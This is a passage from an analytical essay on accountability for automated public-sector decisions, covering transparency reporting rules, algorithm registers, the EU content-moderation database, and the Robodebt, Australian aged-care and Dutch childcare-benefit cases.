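Part of the reply comes from the safety researchers themselves, who favour a "just culture" in which people can safely admit an honest mistake but still answer for wilful or reckless conduct. EU aviation law has followed this principle since 2014. Airline staff who report an incident should not suffer for what they reveal, unless they acted deliberately or showed a gross disregard for an obvious risk. Hirvonen thinks official accountability can accommodate the same idea if criminal punishment is kept for serious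 failings, but she accepts that it is too early to copy the aviation rules into public administration.

An organisation can also be made to pay for a mistake even if the person who reports it is protected. The agency could promise its quality controller that he will not lose his job and still owe each wrongly refused claimant 2,000. The Michigan case doesn't suggest that agencies learn faster when nobody threatens them either. Bauserman's protest had been pending for months when he sued, and the agency cleared him three weeks later, although that may have been a coincidence.

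The agency would still need a reason to let the quality controller disclose wrongful refusals. A law could provide one by charging the agency more for those that outsiders discover than for those it reports itself. If an outside audit had an even chance of exposing all 1,500, reporting them would save the agency money only if the charge for discovered refusals were at least roughly double the charge for reported ones.

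## Public reporting

Charging an agency more for the errors that outsiders discover works only if outsiders have a fair chance of discovering them. Supporters of public reporting expect it to provide that chance. In their account, the agency publishes a fact, someone who can interpret it asks a question about it, and the agency has to answer.

Suppose the example agency reports 30,000 refusals, 8,000 more than in the year before it adopted the software. A housing charity that often helps people with irregular pay sees the figure and asks how the software measures income. The agency may ignore a charity, but if a member of the parliamentary committee asks the same question, the director has to explain the twelvefold rule in public. The rule stays in place if the agency never publishes the figure, if the charity has no time to read it, or if nobody with power over the director takes an interest.

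### Finding out whether software decides

In Australia, 64 statutes let federal bodies use computer programs to make decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information and privacy, identified 23 agencies with that authority and searched their websites much as a member of the public would. According to the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, four agencies, or 17 per cent, disclosed that they used automated decision-making. Nine more referred to automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published guidelines or a policy on automated decision-making, and the four that disclosed using it did not make clear how they did so.

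An agency may have the authority to automate and not use it, so the 17 per cent is not a compliance rate. The OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they automate. It looked for outside evidence, such as press articles, and found some for two or three of the other 19 (its summary and its table give different numbers). If those were the only others that automate, most of the agencies with something to disclose had disclosed it, but outsiders can't tell whether they were. The Cornell researchers had the same difficulty with New York's employers and their published audits.

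One regulator in the review had an easily found statement that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. But the OAIC learned from an explanatory document attached to a legal instrument that the regulator's online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may well have been true, since a fee calculator is not AI, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether software made decisions. The example agency could publish the same statement about the twelvefold rule.

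Australia's Freedom of Information Act gives agencies some reason to be more open. It requires them to publish the rules and practices they apply in decisions that affect the public. If an agency doesn't publish a rule, the rule must not disadvantage a person who could lawfully have avoided its effect had she known about it. The woman with the overdue wages could argue that she would have waited a month before claiming. But she can use this protection only if she learns of the unpublished rule.

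The OAIC considers that agencies must publish information about their automated decision-making, but its guidelines did not say so at the time of the review. It has since drafted new guidelines that refer to the review's recommendations, according to the Law Council of Australia's *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines*. Guidelines alone may not be enough. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, but many of these are hard to find or tell the reader little, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

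### The Australian duty from December 2026

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires federal agencies and the businesses it covers to describe automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies under three conditions, which Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* sets out:

- the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it;
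- the decision could reasonably be expected to affect somebody's rights or interests significantly, for better or worse;
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must then state what kinds of personal information the programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they substantially help people to make. The duty therefore still applies when an officer is at the end of the process, whereas Finland's safeguards would not. The rule covers decisions made after it begins, even if the organisation collected the data earlier (Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*). On 30 September, the OAIC published material to help organisations comply.

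Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) reports that the OAIC would ordinarily treat decisions about eligibility for housing assistance as covered. It adds that even a spreadsheet with formulas can be a relevant program, so the twelvefold rule would not be excluded for being too simple. Organisations that fail to comply may face civil penalties.

The weakness is the word "kinds", which would let the example agency comply by writing that it uses income information to decide automatically whether people qualify for housing benefit. The woman would learn that software had refused her, which is worth knowing, but not that it had multiplied one payment by twelve. The OAIC wants policies to let readers ask for more information and challenge decisions, and much will depend on what agencies send to people who ask.

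A royal commission on Robodebt recommended that government make its business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The government has since given the Attorney-General the task of designing a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026.

### Two registers of government algorithms

Britain and the Netherlands publish descriptions of individual systems in central registers, so readers do not have to search each agency's website and can at least ask why a system is missing.

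The British register follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government first published in November 2021. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. Few bodies submitted records while this was voluntary. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to take part, and by May 2025 the register had 59 records, 53 of them from the previous twelve months (Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025)). An official who worked on the standard acknowledged in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that a mandate alone does not produce immediate action, because departments first have to find their own algorithms.

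*Designing transparency for government AI*, hosted by the OECD, reports 125 records by spring 2026. The government says departments had by then published records for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. That leaves out newer tools, tools that departments overlooked, and many of the public bodies attached to departments, which make a large share of the decisions.

The Dutch register, the Algoritmeregister, opened in December 2022 and takes entries from municipalities, provinces, ministries and national agencies. By 2025 it had roughly a thousand entries, far more than the British register, although the Netherlands has only about a quarter of Britain's population. But the Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2024 that central government bodies had registered only about 5 per cent of the AI systems they told it about, although some of those systems were experiments that nobody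 would expect to find in the register.

Entries in both registers describe how a system is supposed to work. A British record names the responsible body and explains what the tool is for, how it fits into a decision, what staff do with its output, which data it uses and how people can appeal. A Dutch entry covers the purpose, legal basis, data and risks, and the role people play. An entry for the example agency might accurately state that the software estimates yearly income from recent pay, and most readers would see nothing wrong with it.

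There is little evidence that anybody uses the registers. The British government says it evaluated in March 2026 how well the records increase public understanding and trust, but Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* gives no results. It describes an analysis of the published records, which cannot establish who reads them. It is also hard to find a Dutch case in which somebody challenged a system because of a register entry and the agency then changed it. The best example of somebody making use of a published record is still the Canadian immigration lawyer who learned from an assessment how software categorised applicants to a youth work programme.

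### Reporting every decision

The EU requires far more of online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that the statement must give the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to seek redress. The platform must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database opened in September 2023 for the largest platforms, and most others have had to contribute since February 2024.

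*Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary, because earlier reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci collected 630 million statements that eight platforms had submitted for the second half of 2025. Reading them all at one per second, without a break, would take twenty years, so in practice the readers are researchers using software.

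These readers cannot see the posts, which the Commission excludes to protect privacy, so nobody can use the database to judge whether a particular removal was right. The information it does contain is often unhelpful. The 2024 paper estimated that more than 99.8 per cent of statements cited the platform's own terms rather than a law, and *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) repeats that figure.

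Ranucci and colleagues think the form is partly to blame. Platforms must choose one of seventeen categories, and "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" includes nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can truthfully choose the vaguer label. Their attempt to measure the overlap with a language model is weaker evidence, because the model's labels often differed from those of the one person who checked them.

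Large platforms also publish summary reports twice a year, so the two accounts can be checked against each other. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two counts of how often each platform had acted on its own initiative against breaches of its terms. These counts should roughly match.

| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
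| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period and then took a median of 30.9 days to report a decision, although the law requires submission "without undue delay". It reported making nearly all its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already noted that X's own reports mentioned automation while its database entries showed none.

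The comparison cannot show which figure is right, and platforms may count differently. It would also miss any removal that a platform left out of both figures. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, found that the categories in Instagram's first report added up to 71 million fewer removals than its total of 76 million. Much of the gap was probably spam, but readers of the first report could not have known this because spam was not listed separately until the next report, where it accounted for 29.6 million of 37 million removals.

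After researchers complained that the summary reports were impossible to compare, the Commission imposed common templates from July 2025. All eight platforms still had problems with formatting, completeness or consistency in their first reports under the new rules. The Commission can open proceedings against a platform that reports badly, but a researcher who spots a discrepancy has no right to an explanation.

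### What a useful report would contain

A register entry describes a system, but to judge whether the system treats people properly, an outsider needs to know what it did last year. The example agency could publish that in a few pages.

| Contents | The example agency's report | British and Dutch registers | Large platforms in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volumes | 100,000 claims and 30,000 refusals | Sometimes | Yes, though the sources conflict |
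| Error rates by group | Separate rates for steady and irregular pay | Rarely more than general performance | By language, with many gaps |
| Appeals and outcomes | 3,000 appeals, 120 successful | The route, not the results | Yes |
| Faults found | The twelvefold rule, its dates and how many people it affected | No | No |
| Past cases reopened | How many people the agency traced, contacted and paid | No | No |

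The choice of which error rate to publish can greatly change how reliable software appears. If the software grants no claims wrongly, the agency can truthfully announce that 98.5 per cent of its 100,000 decisions are correct, even though one refusal in twenty is wrong. YouTube reported that its moderation of user content was 98.9 per cent accurate, but that its recall, the share of offending items that the software catches, was 0.15 per cent. Trujillo and colleagues question what these figures mean, since YouTube reported a recall of almost 100 per cent for advertisements. Still, when offending items are rare, software can score very well on accuracy and miss nearly all of them.

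An average error rate also doesn't show which groups bear the errors. Suppose 5,000 of the refused claimants have irregular pay and 1,200 of the 1,500 wrongful refusals fall on them. Their error rate is 24 per cent, against 1.2 per cent for the other 25,000. A random sample of 500 refusals would include about 83 people with irregular pay, about 20 of them wrongly refused, and about 417 others, about five of them wrongly refused. That is enough to show the difference if the auditor records how each person was paid. EU law similarly requires platforms to report the accuracy of their software in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24.

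An agency might report no faults because it performs very well or because it never checked for them. It should therefore publish how many decisions reviewers checked, how it chose those decisions, and whether the reviewers applied the statute or the software's own rules. It should also publish the results beside the forecast from its impact assessment so that committee members can quickly compare the two.

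### Gaming and trade secrets

Agencies object that public reporting helps people cheat and exposes suppliers' secrets. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* says that information should stay private if publishing it could allow "gaming", obstruct law enforcement or harm someone's commercial interests.

Like the German tax offices, a benefits agency may need to hide the tests it uses to choose cases for checking. It can still publish how many claims it flagged and how many of the people flagged were honest. Secrecy about the rules for who is entitled to money is harder to justify. A claimant who knows about the twelvefold rule might wait a month to apply, but she would then get a benefit the statute entitles her to. None of the five items in the agency's report would help anyone cheat.

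A supplier can have a fair claim to keep its source code from competitors. But the woman needs only one sentence about how the software treated her wages, and an agency can refuse to buy software if it can't publish the rules the software uses to decide claims, though it might then pay more or have fewer suppliers to choose from. Australia's new duty lets organisations leave out commercially confidential information, but, according to Legal 500, only if disclosure could harm their commercial interests and not merely attract criticism. The organisation initially makes that judgement itself, and it can easily confuse the two when criticism would lose it customers.

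Loi and Spielkamp distinguish direct accountability to the public, through publication, from indirect accountability, through auditors who examine what the public cannot see. Indirect accountability would suit fraud tests well. But after analysing 16 sets of guidelines on AI in public administration, they concluded that the debate needed to be clearer about what auditors are entitled to. An auditor can act for the public only if neither the agency nor its supplier can refuse to show her the rules.

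## Cases that tested the institutions

From 2015 to 2020 the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to raise debts against welfare recipients by a method that had no basis in law. The government's own lawyers, a tribunal, an ombudsman, the Senate and the courts each had some authority over the scheme. It still had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

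Few failures of this kind are as well documented as Robodebt. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents, according to the preface to its report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of them about safeguards that had detected the fault but failed to end it.

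### How averaging made a debt

Unemployment and student benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held only a total for each job, often covering a whole year. Robodebt's software compared that total with the income people had reported to the benefits agency. If they didn't match, it sent the person a request for an explanation. If no payslips arrived, it spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had given and recalculated the benefit.

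Suppose a man earned $1,600 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost his job and drew a benefit of $540 a fortnight for the second half. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. He earned nothing while claiming, so he was entitled to all $7,020 he received.

One recipient's employer reported paying him 20,800 dollars for the year. The software spread this evenly over 26 fortnights, which gave 800 dollars a fortnight, and someone with that income would be entitled to a benefit of only 190 dollars. Although he owed nothing, the software calculated that he had been overpaid 350 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of 4,550 dollars. The department could add a recovery fee of 10 per cent.

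Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but few people on these benefits do. The example agency's twelvefold rule makes the opposite mistake, multiplying one payment by twelve to get a year's income. Both methods give wrong results for people whose earnings vary.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer looked into a mismatch before raising a debt, and could use the department's legal powers to get payslips from an employer. That limited the department to about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, the person accused had to find the payslips instead, which might be several years old, and enter the figures on a website. At its height the system started about 20,000 cases a week.

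Officers with time to make a phone call would have prevented many of the false debts, but they would not have settled whether averaging was lawful. The department kept averaging when later versions of the scheme brought staff back into more of the cases.

### Who noticed, and who could stop it

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which made welfare policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal went to Cabinet the following year without that warning. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised the department that averaging was unlawful, and the department left the advice in draft. Legal advice is not binding, so a client can set it aside. The commission recommended that officials attach such advice to any new policy proposal, and that within three months they either finalise draft advice or record why they have not.

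Staff objected too. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, who worried in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with lawyers or outside groups. Her director agreed but felt he had no time. Other public servants told the commission that they had felt silenced, and some left. Klonick's point is that an organisation learns from the people who handle individual cases, but this happens only where managers want to hear from them.

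From early 2017, some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, among them the law professor Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. As Justice Kyrou, then the tribunal's president, explains in the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the first tier heard these cases in private, with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. The department could have appealed to a second tier and defended averaging there, but it did not. The people who had won were free of their debts, while everyone else kept receiving letters and had no way of knowing that a tribunal had ruled against the method. A department that accepts unpublished losses without appealing can keep using an unlawful rule as long as few people challenge it.

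The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry into robodebt in January 2017. His office suspected that the scheme was unlawful and questioned its legality in a draft report. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that the department withheld documents that would have confirmed the suspicion, and that the published report left the questions out. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman at the time, told the commission that he should have referred the matter to a tribunal. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the commission concluded that the inquiry "did more harm than good" because the scheme's defenders could use it to deflect criticism.

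In June 2017 a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme until the government had dealt with its unfairness, but the government continued it. Senators can question a minister, but they depend heavily on what the minister finds out and passes on. The New Daily (2023) quotes the commission's finding that if Christian Porter, the social services minister, had promptly asked for advice on the scheme's legal basis in early 2017, the "probable result" would have been the end of the scheme.

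Lawsuits ended the scheme. Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in February 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The department then recalculated her debt as zero, which threatened to end the case before a judge could rule, much as Michigan's agency had dropped its MiDAS accusations once Bauserman sued. Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In September 2019 the government's most senior legal adviser told it that averaging was unlawful. In November, more than three years after the online system opened, the government stopped relying on averages alone and agreed to a court order declaring Amato's debt invalid. The court could have decided the question from the start, but it needed a claimant with free lawyers and a reason to continue once her own debt was gone.

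Robodebt had taken more than 750 million dollars from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public*. In May 2020 the government promised refunds. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that added 112 million dollars, or about 280 dollars per person before legal costs if shared equally among everyone who had paid. After the royal commission revealed how much officials had known, the claimants' lawyers went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million. The state therefore bore a much larger share of the harm than in Michigan. But all of this money came after the scheme had stopped, so it could only deter future schemes, and it did not come out of the budgets of the officials who had designed Robodebt.

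Nor has anyone gone to court as a defendant. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025 after criticism from its own inspector. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of the reply to his first request. Canberra Daily reports that the anti-corruption commission found corrupt conduct by one other official and none by Scott Morrison, the minister who had sponsored the proposal. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions people had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal trial. A forum that can compel people to explain themselves may therefore lose the ability to punish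 them. But Australians learned what happened, which a trial limited to admissible evidence might never have established.

### What Australia changed

The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. It has moved fastest on the tribunal.

| What the commission recommended | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish first-tier welfare rulings that have wider consequences | The tribunal that replaced the old one in October 2024 must publish rulings with significant legal or policy implications |
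| Restore a council to review how the government makes administrative decisions | Parliament restored it in the law that created the new tribunal |
| Consider one legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and rules open to independent experts | Consultation finished in January 2025, and there is no statute yet |
| Consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | No such body yet |

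If rulings had been published in 2017, a charity that read Carney's decisions could have told its clients to appeal. The commission asked the government only to "consider" acting on automation, a request that is easy to accept. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises the consultation on a framework. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the government listed the framework, which the Attorney-General is to design, among its AI safety priorities on 20 July 2026, alongside privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety. Independent MP Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would make a framework compulsory, but bills from outside the government seldom become law in Australia.

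Parliament examines automation one bill at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns departments that Senate committees will ask whether a bill lets software make discretionary or evaluative decisions, as the disability insurance bill would, and whether software might apply fixed criteria to cases that each need judgement on their merits.

The Targeted Compliance Framework, another automated welfare system, suspends or cancels the payments of job seekers who miss their obligations. Parliament changed the law on cancellations, but officials did not change the computer system to match. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* records that in November 2024 departmental staff briefed the Ombudsman's office about cancellations that might be unlawful. This was an improvement on 2017, when officials hid this kind of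 information from the same office. But nobody had noticed the mismatch in time to protect the people who lost their payments, and the media later reported failures in the system going back to 2018.

### The tool that assessors cannot overrule

The most direct test of the reforms came in November 2025, when a new programme, Support at Home, began paying for older Australians' care at home. An assessor visits the applicant and records the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. Both follow fixed rules and do not learn from data. The levels run from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, and being placed one level too low can cost a person 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last,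 someone’s listening*.

An assessor who thinks the result is wrong can no longer change it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the government decided to remove the override before its 2024–25 budget. HelloCare (2025) notes that a year later the department's guide still told assessors they could accept or adjust the result.

By law, a person still makes the decision. According to internal emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official called a delegate decides the funding level but must follow the method the rules prescribe. A trained person meets the applicant and another puts their name to the outcome, but neither has any power over it, whereas the officer with four minutes per refusal could at least stop one.

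The department has a serious reason for this. Money for aged care is limited, and assessors who could adjust results might give more to people who argue well or whom they like. Green's evidence that American judges often overrode risk scores to defendants' disadvantage is a reason not to assume that overrides are merciful. But Green would let an algorithm decide alone only if rigorous tests had shown it to be trustworthy. The Hindustan Times article reports no published evidence that the tool predicts what care people turn out to need. The tool's designers relied on experts' estimates instead. One designer, Lynda Henderson, said she felt "fury" at what the government had done with it.

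Complaints arrived quickly. By April 2026 about 800 people had asked for a review. Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for 541 requests:

- reviewers confirmed 92 decisions;
- they changed or set aside 132;
- applicants withdrew 215;
- 102 had no legal standing.

Reviewers altered 132 of the 224 decisions they judged, or 59 per cent. As with the Medicare appeals, this is not an error rate, but it is high enough that a department looking for faults should have wanted to know what the 132 had in common. Until June 2026, assessors could not correct their own typing errors, and the applicant needed a 90-day review. HelloCare (2026) points out that assessors can now alter what goes into the system but not what comes out.

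The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April and published his report on 26 October 2026, less than a year after the tool became compulsory. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The public could not learn how answers became results, and the department could not show that its trials supported the current rules. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains that the 22,000 live trials the department cited from 2023 had tested earlier versions. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* adds that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. That undermines the defence that the tool makes assessments consistent, because its results can only be as consistent as the answers people enter.

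The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two of the royal commission's recommendations, on transparency and on an auditing body. The criticism about the auditing body seems a little harsh, since the commission had addressed the government as a whole. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, twenty days before the report. The approaching deadline may have partly prompted this, and the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts would be able to reproduce a result from the information.

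His investigation did not test whether the results were clinically right, so nobody knows how often they are wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a family whose mother faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs. One family's complaint cannot show how common such waits are, and an assessor who could override the results might have sent someone else to the back of the queue.

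The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation. The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, whose party was in government throughout Robodebt, had already introduced a bill in June to restore the override, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). In November a Senate committee also called for a change in the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government has promised a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027 and an independent review of the tool by mid-2027.

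The mechanisms have so far worked better than they did in 2017. The Ombudsman published his doubts this time, and the department had to answer them in public. Detecting the problems took months instead of years. The power to change the system remains with the government that designed it, and the people assessed in the meantime have had to accept the results or ask for a review.

### Officials who did open the file

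Neither Australian case refutes the objection that a human decision-maker with real authority would have prevented the harm. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal partly tests this objection, because officials there handled the cases that software flagged.

Dutch parents receive a benefit towards the cost of childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the tax authority used a risk classification model to score applications, and staff reviewed the ones with the highest risk scores. Officials could ask for documents, stop the payments and demand the money back. They also pursued suspected fraud without the model. NL Times' *Investigation launched into ethnic profiling at Dutch Tax Authority* reports that a childminding agency noticed an employee's spreadsheet recording parents' second nationality.

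The software made the selection worse. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office's use of dual nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Among the thousand highest risk scores, 82.3 per cent belonged to households with incomes under 20,000 euros, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*. Poorer families also receive more of this benefit, which may explain part of that figure. BTW Media rightly distinguishes selecting a case from deciding it.

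The greatest harm came from what officials did next. Suppose childcare cost a family 12,000 euros a year, the benefit covered 9,000, and the parents could prove payment of only 2,500 of the remaining 3,000. The tax authority treated the whole claim as invalid and demanded all 9,000 back, eighteen times the shortfall. A person could see that this was absurd, but staff applied the rule about as faithfully as software would have, because they had instructions to apply it strictly and flagged files did not show why the model had rated a family as high-risk.

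The Dutch safeguards worked no better than Australia's. In 2017 a lawyer in the benefits office advised that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group that year. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost and their appeals did not expose the fault. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023) describes the scandal as a failure of control by parliament and the courts, both before and after the rules took effect. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, summarised in Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), called those in power "blind to people" and warned that the same thing could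 happen again.

Penalties were small compared with the harm. The data protection authority fined the tax office 2.75 million euros over the benefits scandal and later fined the finance ministry 3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Compensation has cost far more. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a report in the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry paid 30,000 euros or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, despite warnings from officials. If that is right, the mistaken payments come to at least 600 million euros, but the report is based on seven sources and some internal documents, so the number is uncertain. Harm is difficult to repair in bulk because checking each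 parent's file is slow for people who have already waited years, while flat payments without a proper check go to some who lost nothing.

In the Dutch case, putting a person between the software and the decision did not make the rule less harsh, because the rule denied officials the authority to reduce a demand. An official who could have reduced one to 500 euros might have saved thousands of families, so the case doesn't show that case reviewers are useless.

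### Counting only the failures

Inquiries examine disasters, and all three cases are included because something went wrong, so they can't show how often institutions fail. A lawyer in another department may have stopped a plan like Robodebt with a short memo, but no royal commission would have investigated that, and the officials who dropped the plan would have had no reason to publicize the decision. An audit that finds a bad rule in its first month appears as a line in an annual report at most. The cases also can't show that a system with individual reviewers would have done better, because nobody ran the same benefit under both systems.

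These cases are better evidence about whether safeguards make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose a scheme faces five safeguards, each with an even chance of stopping it. If those chances are independent, all five fail only about 3 per cent of the time. But if all five depend on one piece of legal advice that the department is hiding, they will tend to fail together, and a sixth that asks the same department for its documents adds little. Robodebt's tribunal was the exception because it could work out from a single claimant's payslips that averaging was wrong, but it could not make the department apply that finding to anyone else.

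## What individual reviewers supply that institutions may not

Nobody has run the same benefit both with and without case reviewers, so each possible loss from removing them has to be considered separately. An agency may lose someone the claimant can question about her case, discretion to depart from a rule, staff who refuse to carry out a bad policy or warn of it early, working knowledge of ordinary claims, and someone to blame. Reviewers do not always supply these things, and institutions can sometimes supply them in other ways.

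### A person to question about this case

An officer can explain a refusal only if she thought about it before approving it, and courts disagree about how much thought to expect. Frank Pasquale (2021) contrasts two rulings in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a member of the American immigration appeals board had decided more than fifty cases in a day, at about ten minutes each, under a policy that let the board uphold decisions without an opinion. The court accepted this because of the board's caseload. In a similar Australian case, a minister had taken 43 minutes to decide two cases with more than 700 pages of material. The judge held that this was too little time for the thinking the law required of the minister.

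The officer with four minutes per refusal would probably fail the Australian test. She could truthfully tell the woman with the overdue wages little more than that she had approved the refusal.

When a decision follows from a fixed rule, though, a claimant does not need the original officer to explain it. The explanation consists of the rule and the facts to which the software applied it, so an officer who first opened the file the next morning could give it. The agency could print such an officer's name on every refusal letter. If 3,000 people called her for twenty minutes each, the calls would take up half of her working year.

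She would also need the power to reopen the claim. Pasquale cites the American rule, from *Morgan v. United States*, that whoever hears a case must decide it. But in Australia's aged care programme, an assessor hears the applicant and an algorithm sets the funding. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that debates about human oversight focus on the official who uses a system and neglect whether the person being judged can understand and question the result.

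The officer may be able to explain a rule that she cannot defend. Reuben Binns, in *Algorithmic accountability and public reason*, holds that decision-makers owe the people affected a justification for their system's outputs. His standard comes from the idea of public reason in political philosophy, roughly that people who hold power should give reasons that those subject to it could accept despite their different beliefs. "We estimate yearly income from recent pay because most people's pay is steady, and we correct the estimate if you send us payslips" might be such a reason, but "Our supplier set it up that way" is not. The people who chose the rule are better placed to give this justification than a case reviewer, who had no part in choosing it.

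An institution has more trouble when the decision needs judgement. If software decides whether a claimant could reasonably afford her rent, an officer who opens the file afterwards cannot recover reasons for the decision, because the software did not weigh the facts as a person would. The officer can only weigh them herself and give reasons for her own decision.

### Discretion to depart from a rule

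Suppose two claimants have the same income, just over the limit, and one spent the winter feeding her sister's children while her sister was in hospital. An officer with discretion could take this into account. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) uses the term "individual justice" for the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison with earlier cases or generalisation from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it.

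Software generalises even when it works well. The twelvefold rule treats every payment alike, and a system that learns from data treats a claimant like the past claimants she resembles. Programmers could add an exception for people who feed their relatives' children, but somebody would first have to recognise the winter as a reason to add it, and the next claimant will have a different reason.

Binns separates individual justice from consistency and from fairness between groups, and the three can conflict. An officer who waives the limit for the sister may be just to her but unfair to a claimant in the next town whose officer enforced it. Green calls this a permanent dilemma for officials who deal with the public, because they must treat everybody alike and also respond to each person's circumstances.

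People may use their discretion less than Binns assumes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines whether judges already follow something like a rule, a flexible standard or a mixture. If officials mostly apply their own unwritten rules, claimants lose less than it seems when software replaces those officials. The paper also gives a more modest reason for letting people override an algorithm, which is that errors in the data or unusual features of the case may make it unreliable. The woman with the overdue wages needs an override of this kind. An officer who corrected her refusal would be applying the statute properly, not departing from it out of sympathy.

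*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, describes how advisers can use their discretion to act on recent and detailed information that an algorithm lacks. But where a good decision depends mostly on accurate prediction, their discretion can make decisions worse. The study also notes that people whom a tool labels "high-risk" may feel stigmatised and strongly prefer a person's judgement, a drawback that accuracy figures don't measure.

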